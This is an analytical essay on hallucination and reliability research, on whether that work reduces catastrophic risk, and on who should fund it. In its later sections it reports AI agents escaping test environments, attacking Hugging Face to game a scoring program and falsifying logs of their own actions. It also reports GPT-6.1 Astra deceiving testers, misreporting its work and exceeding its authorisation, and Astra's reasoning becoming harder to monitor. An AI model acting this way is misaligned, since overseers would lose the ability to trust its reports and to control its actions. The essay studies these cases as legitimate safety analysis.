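OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model produces a second output, called a confession, after its normal answer. In it, the model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. During training, a separate scoring model rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting a violation doesn't lower the reward for the main answer, because a model that lost reward for its admissions would learn to stop making them.

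In one example, a user asked for a letter from a chef with sentences alternating between exactly 12 and 18 words. The model wrote in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then labelled the sentences "(12)" and "(18)" as if it had counted them. The first sentence has 11 words. The labels resemble o3's claim to have tested a prime number. In its confession, the model wrote that it had failed to meet the word counts.

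OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. From OpenAI's description, that seems to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model broke its instructions in 40% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11% of its violations.

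Another experiment deliberately used a scoring model that was easy to fool. As the model being trained learned to exploit it, its main answers got worse, but its confessions became more accurate, until it admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI attributes this to the truth usually being easier to tell than a story consistent enough to pass. That may not hold for a more capable model with a simple story to tell. OpenAI calls the work a limited-scale proof of concept.

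Nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. Confessions therefore can't replace work on accuracy. A model that mistakes a familiar name for real knowledge can't confess the error, because it hasn't detected it. Confessions are more useful in the fourth case, where the assistant has the information it needs to report that it sent an unauthorised email. But confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it, so the landlord would learn of the email only after the tenant had received the notice.

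Customers might not pay much for this kind of honesty. In research on models that state things they believe to be false, Anthropic imagines a "truth serum" that makes a model truthful to the best of its knowledge. It notes that side effects, such as refusing harmless role-play, might limit the model's commercial value. Even then, the developer could use the honest version internally to audit the one it sells.

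### Judging statements instead of intentions

Because it is so uncertain what models believe, there is a good argument for a standard that doesn't depend on their beliefs. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes holding AI systems to a standard of not stating falsehoods. Enforcing this only requires comparing a system's statements with the facts, whereas enforcing honesty requires establishing what the system believes. The proposal concentrates on negligent falsehoods rather than demanding perfection. A falsehood is negligent if the statement was unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this.

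The poor record of lie detectors makes this proposal look better than it did in 2021. The proposal also fits how courts and customers already behave. The tribunal in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* didn't need to ask what the chatbot believed about bereavement fares. A truthfulness standard covers the invented birthday, the false poverty rate and the imaginary test, and a developer can't excuse them by arguing that the model was sincere. It is probably the better standard for most commercial uses, because buyers can check whether a model meets it.

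A truthfulness standard works less well where nobody else can check the facts. When a model denies having a hidden goal, the main evidence may be inside the model, and comparing its statement with the world won't help. A developer can also improve on a truthfulness standard either by making the model less willing to contradict what it knows or by teaching it more facts. The MASK results suggest that a model can learn more facts without becoming less willing to contradict what it knows.

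A system can also meet the standard while doing things nobody authorised. Hollinsworth and colleagues mention agents in 2026 that escaped their test environments and hacked companies, and an agent could do either without making a false statement. In the landlord's case, the simplest protection is to block the assistant from sending email without her approval. That works even if the assistant is inaccurate or dishonest, and improving its answers would not provide the same protection.

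## How much reliability work reduces catastrophic risk

Work on accuracy might help prevent catastrophes in three ways. Methods for catching wrong answers might also catch dangerous behaviour. People who rely on AI for high-stakes decisions, or for research on AI safety, would have fewer wrong answers to act on. And companies that learn to test products, keep logs and report failures for their customers' sake might do the same for graver dangers. This work helps most where a disaster would start with an honest mistake, and much less where a person misuses a model or a model acts against its instructions, because better answers won't keep an assistant within its instructions.

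### Which methods carry over

Suppose a developer has good tools for checking its legal assistant and wants to use them on a model that writes the developer's own security software. Anyone can look up a legal citation, but perhaps nobody knows whether the new software is secure, so the developer has no right answer to compare it with. The model could also leave a weakness in the software deliberately, whereas nobody suspected the legal assistant of inventing cases to sabotage its users. It therefore matters whether each method needs a known right answer to train or check against, and whether it assumes that the model isn't trying to mislead.

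For calibration, the answer to both questions is yes. A developer can check whether a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence only if the developer knows which answers were right. It can run this check on ordinary questions and hope that the model's confidence means the same thing on questions nobody can answer yet. That's a reasonable hope if the model makes honest mistakes, but a model that was trying to mislead could claim 95% confidence in a lie.

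Claim checking needs a trustworthy source, but it doesn't depend on the model's honesty. If a contract sets a notice period of 30 days and the model's answer gives 60, a good checker will find the mismatch whether the model misread the contract or lied about it. A model could still mislead by making only true statements and leaving out an important fact.

Developers can compare a model's repeated answers without knowing the right one. They need known answers only to choose the cut-off for blocking a response. But a model that tells the same lie ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, so its answer isn't blocked. Abstention training needs questions with known answers because it rewards the model for being right. It also can't distinguish real ignorance from a false "I don't know" about a dangerous subject.

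Probes for invented names and dates are trained on labelled examples and can miss lies. Lie detectors are meant to detect lies directly, but they must be trained on known lies and have often failed on unfamiliar kinds. Confessions need a scoring model that can check whether they are true. This is easy when a model confesses to writing a sentence with 11 words instead of 12, but hard when it confesses to leaving a subtle vulnerability in security software.

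People can use a log of an agent's actions to check what it did without already knowing the correct answers, even if the model is deceptive, as long as the model can't alter the log.

| Method | Needs a known right answer? | Assumes the model isn't trying to mislead? | Likely use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes | Yes | Honest mistakes only |
| Claim checking | Needs a trusted source | No, but omissions get through | Good wherever a source exists |
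| Comparing repeated answers | Only to set the cut-off | Yes | Honest mistakes that vary |
| Abstention training | Yes | Yes | Honest mistakes, and perhaps agents that won't give up |
| Probes for invented details | Yes, in training | Largely | Small |
| Lie detectors | Yes, known lies | No | Potentially large, but unreliable so far |
| Confessions | Yes, in training | Partly | Violations that the model itself detects |
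| Action logs | No | No, if the model can't alter them | Good, if someone reads them |

Claim checking and logs rank highest for reducing catastrophic risk. But companies would need logs even if their models never got a fact wrong, so crediting logs to hallucination work would be generous. Abstention training and answer comparison, which target guessing most directly, rank lower.

### Errors in high-stakes decisions

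In 2026, at the height of the Iran conflict, American forces prepared to board a Chinese cargo ship because of a chatbot's mistake, according to four anonymous sources who spoke to CNN (The Maritime Executive, *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*). By their account, a military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot drew on classified and public information and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst didn't notice the error, used AI again to put the report into the usual format, and sent it up the chain of command. Aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation.

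One of CNN's sources said the mistake had almost started a war, according to TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'*, but that may be an exaggeration. A boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic dispute, though many such disputes end without fighting. The Pentagon didn't comment, and nobody has said publicly what the cargo really was.

If the account is right, it's the best example of a catastrophic risk that ordinary hallucination work would reduce. Nothing in it suggests that the chatbot was trying to mislead anyone, and the analyst had documents to check the claim against. The kind of claim checker that companies already buy for customer-service chatbots might have caught the error, and so might an analyst who read the manifest. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the armed forces had no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in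 target selection.

Safety researchers also depend on accurate AI tools. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of the agents' hacking abilities. Two staff members from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They had more than 70,000 messages and files to make sense of, and used an automated classifier to sort the messages by purpose. The classifier was so poor at distinguishing attempts to trick the test's scoring program from attempts to tamper with logs that they merged the two categories. A more accurate classifier would have given them a clearer picture of what the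 agents were doing.

This kind of benefit could grow if AI systems take on more safety research. But errors are hardest to spot in that work, because researchers often ask questions nobody has answered. A deceptive model could also do the most damage there.

### Testing, logging and incident reports

Charlotin's database of court decisions gives lawyers a public but incomplete record of AI failures. METR has started a similar record for agents. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents involving the leading developers' agents. Some agents had escaped from their tests, some had done things their users didn't want, and others had faked their results. A faked result is a product fault as well as a warning sign, so a programmer whose agent falsely claims to have run a test would want to report it,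 and a safety researcher could use the same report.

METR wants companies to track such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would need to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Customers rarely ask for that much access, so a company that kept records only to satisfy them would probably allow much less.

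Incident lists can also include events in which nobody came to harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that distinguishes incidents from hazards. OECD's *CIA Director Compares Advanced AI to Digital Nuclear Weapons* (2026), an entry on export controls for two Anthropic models, explains that the event involved a credible risk of serious harm but no actual harm. The planned boarding of the Chinese ship was a near miss of a different kind. Recording it is useful because it exposed a fault before anyone was harmed, but customers have little reason to report errors that did them no harm.

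The attack on Hugging Face exposed two weaknesses in relying on commercial practice. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Customers therefore could not have complained about it or switched to a competitor.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team noticed in late May that agents were communicating and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who responded to a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this was, and the tests resumed. Better logs wouldn't have solved that problem, because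 the information already existed but hadn't reached the people who could have stopped the tests.

### Safetywashing

A more basic objection is that truthfulness scores may mostly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested this on contemporary models in *Safetywashing*, a paper named after their term for presenting capability gains as progress on safety. Many of these researchers worked at the Center for AI Safety, which later helped create the MASK benchmark.

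They began by giving each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests, such as school mathematics and medical exam questions, and rescaled each test so that its results had the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighting of the tests that set the models furthest apart. In symbols,

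capability score = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

where each *z* is the model's rescaled result on one test and each *w* is that test's weight. A model that does well on one test tends to do well on the others, so this one number captured about 71% of the variation in the results. Among the models they list as examples, it ran from −7.56 for a very small Qwen model to 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B.

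Next they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their results on each safety test. With five models, it falls from 1 to 0.9 if two neighbours swap places, and to −1 if the whole order reverses. Ren and colleagues scored every safety test so that higher meant safer. For comparison, two capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with each other, and the researchers called anything below 0.40 low. These are some of the results for chat models:

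| Safety measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Calibration, measured by Brier score | 0.96 |
| Calibration, measured by RMS calibration error | 0.20 |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer (sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Resisting attempts by people to get round its safeguards | −0.31 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |
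| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −0.86 |

(For the two calibration measures, the comparison is with accuracy on the same questions instead of the capability score.)

TruthfulQA has 817 questions that can lead a model to repeat popular errors. More capable models scored higher on it almost as reliably as they did on exams, even though it looks like a test of character. Scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the amount of computing power used in training. A developer could therefore raise a model's truthfulness score just by training a bigger one.

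The two calibration results differ so much because the Brier score mixes calibration with accuracy. It is the sum of two averages:

Brier score = average of (share right − confidence)² + average of share right × (1 − share right)

A lower Brier score is better. A model that claims 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09, because the first term is 0 and the second is 0.9 × 0.1. A model that claims 60% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Both are perfectly calibrated, so their RMS calibration error, which is the square root of the first term, is 0, but the more accurate model has a much better Brier score. A company that cited a better Brier score as proof that its new model was better calibrated might only have shown that the model was more accurate.

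The negative correlations are the most important for catastrophic risk. Models that avoided more misconceptions also tended to have more knowledge that would help someone make a weapon. Ren and colleagues reject the idea that greater capability improves every aspect of safety, because it improves truthfulness and the means of mass harm together. A user planning harm also benefits from correct answers. Big Technology's *Why Are We All Just Waiting For The Inevitable AI-Driven Catastrophe*, a commentary from November 2026, argues that people misusing AI are a likelier cause of disaster than a model acting on its own. Its examples include hackers who used commercial models against hundreds of financial targets in Latin America.

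A reliability gain that comes from capability can still matter. If a more capable chatbot had read the Chinese ship's manifest correctly, the boarding teams would have stayed where they were, whether the improvement came from safety research or from a larger training run. Ren and colleagues partly accept this. They expect a safety property that tracks capability to improve as models do, and they conclude that safety researchers should work on something else. Their argument is about where to put effort and doesn't deny the benefit. But the benefit is limited to the errors that a better model avoids, and whether total risk falls depends on how much the dangerous abilities grow at the same time.

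The study also has limits. It included models of very different sizes, and tiny models are bad at nearly everything, which raises the correlation between any two tests that require knowledge. The ranking could be quite different among the few leading models that a law firm or an army would consider. TruthfulQA also rewards right answers, whereas much of the newer work on hallucination teaches models to decline when they would probably be wrong.

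Later results suggest that this difference matters. MASK repeated the comparison in 2025 with a measure of lying, and found that models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. Hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience don't seem to follow capability either. In the September 2026 list from Jackson and colleagues, the lowest rates after MiniCPM5-1B belonged to G9v3-3B and G9v3-39A5B, at 12% and 13%, while the highest accuracy belonged to versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Models evidently don't need to know a lot to be willing to abstain. These are only the top entries on a leaderboard, though, and a correlation across all the models might show something different.

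A developer that presents higher accuracy as higher safety can fairly be accused of safetywashing. The accusation is weaker against abstention training, which teaches models to decline to answer when they are unsure, a behavior they don't acquire automatically as they get larger.

### More accuracy, more delegation

Total errors can rise even when the error rate really falls, because people may give a better model more work. Suppose an intelligence office has a chatbot assess 1,000 cargoes a month and 4% of the assessments are wrong, which makes 40 errors. A new model gets only 2% wrong, so the office trusts it more and gives it 3,000 cargoes a month, which makes 60 errors. When the error rate halves, total errors fall only if the number of assessments less than doubles.

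That calculation leaves out any errors people used to make on the other 2,000 cargoes. If human analysts assessed them and got 5% wrong, they made 100 errors, and the office's total has fallen from 140 to 60. If they got 1% wrong, the total has stayed at 60. The new model makes things worse if the analysts got less than 1% wrong, or if nobody used to assess those cargoes and the office now acts on reports it would never have had.

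Delegation also affects how many errors people catch. Suppose the analysts checked the old model's work closely enough to catch 90% of its 40 errors, so 4 got through. If they relax and catch only half of the new model's 60 errors, 30 get through. They may have good reason to relax. When 4% of assessments are wrong, a checker finds an error in every 25 she reads, on average. At 2% she finds one in every 50, and checking starts to seem like a waste of time.

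It is less certain whether people behave like this. *Hallucinations In Organization-Backed AI Advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how users respond to false answers and argues that it often fails to distinguish between suspecting that an answer is wrong, checking it, and acting on it. An analyst with a deadline might suspect that a report is wrong but act on it without checking it. A more accurate model would then reduce her errors without making her more careless, because she already wasn't checking.

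Delegation is growing. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million American defence personnel used the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service within five months. But the defence secretary had announced a strategy to speed up the use of AI that January, so accuracy may not have been the reason. Developers also use reliability to encourage delegation. In its launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI invites users to hand over tasks with more confidence because the model is better at understanding what they want and restraining itself.

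Catastrophic risk depends more on which kinds of decisions rely on AI than on how many do. An army that uses a chatbot to draft a million more emails adds many small errors, but it could do far more harm with far fewer errors if it stopped reading the documents behind its targeting reports.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test case

In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led AA-Omniscience on net score. That same month, OpenAI named it the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for handling dangerous abilities. Expert testers found that without its usual safeguards, Astra could break into well-protected browsers and operating systems through previously unknown flaws. The version on general sale refuses more advanced requests of this kind.

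Using the net score to judge catastrophic risk would have ranked Astra the safest model on the list just as OpenAI announced its most serious cyber warning so far. There's no sign that learning to abstain made Astra better at hacking. More likely, OpenAI improved both abilities in the same round of development, and the test doesn't measure hacking ability.

Astra also stayed within its instructions better, at least on OpenAI's own tests. One test, modelled on the Hugging Face attack, gave models very hard or impossible hacking tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when it ran without the safeguards used in products, and Astra never did. The hallucination rate fell from 12.2% to 4.2% on an internal test that seems to concern false claims about the model's own abilities.

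General capability doesn't explain these gains very well. In OpenAI's table, the two models score almost the same on Artificial Analysis' overall Intelligence Index, at 60.9 for Sol and 61.2 for Astra. The gains are therefore better evidence of real safety progress than a rising TruthfulQA score would be, but they aren't evidence that the work on factual reliability carried over. OpenAI credits a research programme aimed at keeping models in line with people's intentions, so it seems to have funded work on restraint separately. The models' similar index scores also obscure a large difference in hacking ability, since Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench test and Sol scored 78.5%.

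Monitoring a model's written reasoning is one safeguard that weakened between Sol and Astra. OpenAI found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor in tests that told the model to evade monitoring. Astra controls its written reasoning better on simple tasks and needs fewer written steps to solve problems. The company says the model still seems to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. Shorter reasoning gives people less to check for dangerous behaviour, but customers who want quick, accurate answers have no obvious reason to object to it.

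### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models' hacking abilities with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended the agents to work alone, without internet access. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated with each other anyway, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

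The agents had the relevant information. In their written reasoning, they described the attack as outside the scope of their task, and Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents also recognised it as unethical. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% soon took part. A model that never misstated a fact could have done the same. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, OpenAI decided that the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the match between a model's behaviour and what people intend) as of security.

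Many agents had already obtained the answers to their tasks by cheating, but they held one important false belief, that the scoring program would check how they got them. OpenAI says its version of the program made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. Better information might have kept the agents away from Hugging Face, but only because they would have known that their earlier cheating had worked.

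The case also matters for checking methods that assume a model isn't trying to mislead. At least 20% of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records examined contained successful falsifications, all small. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that reasoned about this wanted to fool the scoring program, not people, but a person reading a falsified log would be misled too. A programmer checking whether her agent ran its tests therefore needs a log that the agent can't edit.

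Hallucination work can help most here by getting models to abstain when they can't solve a task. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the attack. OpenAI concluded that agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some took bigger risks the longer they worked.

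The incentive to cheat resembles the one that makes models guess. If training gives a point for passing a task and nothing for anything else, a cheat with a 5% chance of working is worth 0.05 points on average, and giving up is worth nothing. If an honest "I couldn't solve this" earned 0.1 points, it would be worth more than that cheat, but also more than a legitimate attempt with an 8% chance of success. A penalty for cheating wouldn't discourage legitimate attempts, but the developer would have to catch the cheats.

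Methods for training a model to say "I don't know" might also help train it to say "I couldn't do it", because the two are similar. This seems the most promising link between the commercial work and the dangerous cases, but it hasn't been properly tested. The studies of abstention training described earlier used exam questions and mathematics problems, and a model that admits it can't name a drug's side effects may still keep trying to finish a task it should abandon. Customers may also value the two admissions differently. A lawyer benefits when a model admits it doesn't know of a relevant case instead of inventing one, but a company that uses an agent to fix its software still needs the software fixed when the agent admits it couldn't do it.

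### A release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI ran into this conflict soon afterwards. On 28 September 2026 it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October. The model deceived testers more than its predecessor had, sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and acted beyond its authorisation without checking back (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, citing the Wall Street Journal). It had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to stopping before the work was done, which OpenAI calls laziness (Digital Trends, *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles.

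Astra's perfect result on the out-of-scope test looks less secure because the next model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Astra, got worse at staying within limits as it got better at finishing its work. Restraint in one version therefore doesn't guarantee restraint in the next, even when a developer is working on it. The reports don't include factual accuracy scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it also hallucinated more.

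The decision could count as evidence that the market rewards this kind of safety. Businesses don't want an agent that misreports its work, and OpenAI gave up a planned product instead of selling them one. But it made the decision two months after the Hugging Face attack became public, while more incidents were coming to light. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* mentions agents that targeted American government websites and broke into Australia's public health insurance system, and says Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. Fear of regulators, public anger and the staff's own worries could each have led to the same decision even if no customer had asked for it. OpenAI still plans to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, after investigating what went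 wrong and training for better behaviour.

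## What outside funding adds where companies already pay

OpenAI has its own reasons to find out why GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work, and the money to do so. A charity that paid for part of that investigation might not change the outcome. The sixth premise, that outside money adds something, therefore depends on what companies would have done without it.

### Three months sooner, or never

Suppose a foundation has $1 million and wants to compare the counterfactual contributions of two proposals, meaning what each would add to what would have happened anyway. The first would fund a checking method that stops a million false answers a month from reaching users. A large developer will finish the same method anyway, but the grant would get it into products three months sooner. The second would fund testing and repairing chatbots in a language that no company plans to work on, which would stop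 100,000 false answers a month.

If newer technology makes both projects obsolete in five years, the checking method will stop 60 million false answers in that time with the grant and 57 million without it, so the grant adds 3 million. The language project will stop 6 million with the grant and none without it. Funding the language project therefore stops twice as many additional false answers, even though that project stops only a tenth as many each month.

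The comparison depends heavily on how sure the foundation is of the developer's plans. If there is a probability *q* that the developer would have abandoned its method, the expected contribution of the first grant, in millions of false answers, is

3 × (1 − *q*) + 60 × *q*

This reaches 6 million when *q* is only about 5%, and 14.4 million at 20%. A foundation can't tell which grant is better unless it can distinguish a 2% chance from a 20% chance. The language project's expected contribution also falls to 3 million if there is an even chance that another charity would have paid for it.

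A grant can also save the developer money. *When is AI safety research harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that when outsiders do work a company would have done, the company has more money left to make its models more capable. A million dollars is a tiny sum to a company that spends billions, but donors who worry about the pace of AI development would count the saving as a drawback.

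### The argument for leaving it to industry

The argument that donors and governments should leave hallucination to companies has four premises:

1. False answers lose developers money, so developers want fewer of them.
2. Developers have the staff, the computers and the access to models that the work requires.
3. They will therefore do it about as soon as anyone with a grant would.
4. Donors could spend the same money on safety work that no customer pays for.

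False answers cost developers more money with some customers than with others, because large law firms test for them while people using a free chatbot often never notice. A company also stops improving a product when the next improvement costs more than it brings in. According to Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025), OpenAI's guide for developers has a section on how much accuracy is "good enough" for production, in both business and technical terms.

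The premise about resources is easy to accept, since only someone who can alter a model can train it to abstain. Companies also spend more on reliability than the usual comparisons suggest. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, a forum post from the research organisation Apart, compared $67 billion a year of investment in AI development with $250 million for AI safety. A reader objected that the $67 billion must include a lot of work on reliability, monitoring and security, because most of the AI work at the reader's own company was on those things. Apart's side replied, "You are completely right."

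Timing is harder to check, because outsiders can't see the companies' schedules. One reason for delay, according to Axios, is that companies raise money by promising that chatbots will replace search engines and agents will replace workers, and dwelling on unreliability undercuts that promise. Slow research may suffer most. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes Hilton, a researcher who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023. He says there was still space then for people whose research had no obvious commercial use, but that staying insulated from commercial pressure is probably different now. So companies may fix product faults promptly and still neglect research into why a model misjudges its own knowledge.

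Whether donors have something better to fund depends on who benefits from each kind of work. *When is AI safety research harmful* gives the example of stopping a chatbot from saying racist things. Few companies can build large models, and the fix may not carry over to other safety problems, so those companies keep much of the benefit. Theoretical research that applies to many kinds of AI is instead a public good. A claim checker for a legal product is like the chatbot fix, but a published method for teaching any model to abstain is closer to the theoretical research, so the argument for leaving that work to industry is weaker.

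Some people go further and think that fixing hallucinations could do harm. In a comment on Mawby and Landes' *AI safety needs startups*, an essay in favour of for-profit safety companies, one reader calls the difficulties of AI development an important brake, and fears what happens once AI stops "messing up and hallucinating". *When is AI safety research harmful* explains how this could work with the example of a robot cleaner that occasionally kills babies. Nobody would buy it, but if researchers fix the fault, the company can afford to build something more powerful. Whether fixing such faults does harm depends on how danger grows. If it grows gradually, every fix reduces some harm, but if dangerous behaviour appears suddenly in a later system, early fixes mainly bring that system closer.

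The reply to the comment says that money and talk of national security drive the race to build AI, so fewer obvious mistakes would hardly affect it. The objection is also weaker against a grant than against hallucination work in general. If the developer would have fixed the problem three months later anyway, the grant makes any resulting speedup in the race start only three months earlier.

### Could the market carry more?

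Mawby and Landes accept that markets price safety badly, but they don't think this means leaving safety to charities. They argue that profitable gaps can stay open for years. Online payments existed in the 1990s, but programmers had no really convenient way to accept them until Stripe offered one in 2010. So somebody may need to start the company that everyone assumes will exist, and Mawby and Landes think starting it even six months sooner could matter. In the worked example, bringing the checking method forward by six months instead of three would make its contribution equal to the language project's.

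They also compare an AI product to a card payment, which passes through several firms before the bank releases the money. Each firm can look for fraud, so it would be odd to leave all the checking to the bank. Hallucination work already resembles this, since a deployer can add retrieval and claim checking to a model it rents.

Their other main argument is that sales show whether a product is useful, while a grant can keep a mistaken research project going for years. That is a fair criticism of grants, but sales are a poor guide to accuracy when buyers can't tell a good tool from a bad one.

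The potential market is large. In *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas*, Eric Ho guessed in 2023 that a mid to high single-digit percentage of all AI spending would go to risk and compliance, a share he thought was similar in finance and cybersecurity. At 5% to 9%, every $100 billion spent on AI would include $5 billion to $9 billion for risk and compliance. Ho later co-founded Goodfire, which sells tools for examining the inside of AI models, and Mawby is also building a safety company, so both stand to gain if they are right. In its post, Apart is optimistic about the market but warns founders to take investment late and keep control, because investors invest for profit.

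If this argument is right, it weakens the claim that existing companies will do everything useful on their own. But that doesn't mean donors should pay, because a venture capitalist could fund the work instead. A donor adds most by helping to start a company that would otherwise not exist, or by paying for work that nobody can sell.

### What the published research covers

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI written from January 2020 to March 2025 at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six American universities. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research and lists hallucination among the subjects with significant gaps.

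Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, a public index of research. OpenAlex has none from Anthropic, so Strauss and colleagues added papers from the websites of Anthropic and OpenAI. They searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk", "bias" and "benchmarking", which roughly halved the collection. They then had a language model judge whether each remaining paper was about safety and reliability, and it rejected most. A model also put each accepted paper into one of eight categories, such as alignment or privacy, using the title and abstract. The paper names three OpenAI models in its descriptions of this work and describes no check against human judgments.

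The eight categories don't include hallucination, so the figure for research on it comes from a separate search for terms such as "hallucinations", "factual error" and "coding errors", rather than from the model's labels. Strauss and colleagues gave each institution credit in proportion to its authors, so a paper with two of its four authors at OpenAI counts as half an OpenAI paper. The percentages here are calculated from their counts.

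| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university papers | Share of company papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucination | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Medical uses | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Disclosure, auditing and standards | 15 | 7 | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| All generative AI | 3,578 | 1,527 | 100% | 100% |

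Twenty-four papers in five years is very few, which is why Strauss and colleagues call it a gap. But accuracy made up twice as large a share of companies' papers as of universities', and it was the companies' most common subject among the eight in that search. On these figures, donors who want to work where companies do least would choose misinformation or medicine over hallucination. The search would also miss papers that used only the terms "calibration" or "factuality", so the true numbers are probably higher for both groups.

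A more serious objection is that counting papers misses product engineering. An engineer who halves ChatGPT's error rate and publishes nothing adds nothing to the count. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents in which developers report test results for new models, and their data ends before the improvement in AA-Omniscience scores began. So we can't infer from the count whether companies spend too little on accuracy.

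The study by Strauss and colleagues is better evidence about what the public gets to learn. They note that companies increasingly keep findings to themselves, and that Google DeepMind's publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. A secret method helps only the customers of the company that developed it, so a grant for a published version could help other companies' customers, even though the work has already been done once.

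Companies also hold the records of how their products behave in use. A foundation can pay researchers to study these records, but it can't make a company hand them over. Strauss and colleagues propose giving limited samples to verified academics and more to accredited auditors who sign confidentiality agreements, while regulators could demand the rest. Under their proposal, companies that shared their records would get some legal protection.

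### Tests that nobody can sell

Buyers who can't judge accuracy need independent tests, but published results are a public good too, so few people will fund them. AI developers have built many of the tests themselves, including OpenAI's SimpleQA, Google DeepMind's FACTS, and HalluLens, which Meta researchers worked on. Artificial Analysis sells subscriptions to businesses and private testing to AI companies, so some of the firms it ranks may also be its customers.

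A test can be harder to trust when an AI company pays for it, even if the test is sound. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, and had access to most of the problems. Epoch disclosed the funding only in December 2024, as OpenAI announced a high score. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders had no way to check whether it kept that agreement.

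Foundations pay for some independent scrutiny. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, the Omidyar Network and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported the study by Strauss and colleagues, who found little research on auditing and standards, even at universities. A grant for another set of short factual questions would probably add little now that AA-Omniscience exists. A grant is more likely to produce something no company would have published if it funds a test of invented details in long reports, or of agents' claims about their own work.

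### People who don't pay

In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen. He had asked ChatGPT about himself, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons. It also correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. Holmen was a user, but ChatGPT could have given the same answer to a neighbour or an employer even if he had never used it, and then he could not have responded by cancelling a subscription. Members and donors fund noyb, and taxpayers fund the regulator, so people outside the AI companies are already paying to deal with errors of this kind. Most of the evidence on how common these errors are comes from individual cases. The low count of company papers on misinformation doesn't help much, because that search also covered spam and phishing, which are deliberate.

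People who use free products may not get checks that cost money on every answer. Many people who go to court without a lawyer probably use free products. Public broadcasters paid for one of the largest tests of these products, a 2025 study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded about 3,000 answers to news questions from the free versions of four assistants. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sources, and major accuracy problems in 20%. The study didn't test paid versions, so it doesn't show how much worse free users fare, and companies have since replaced the models.

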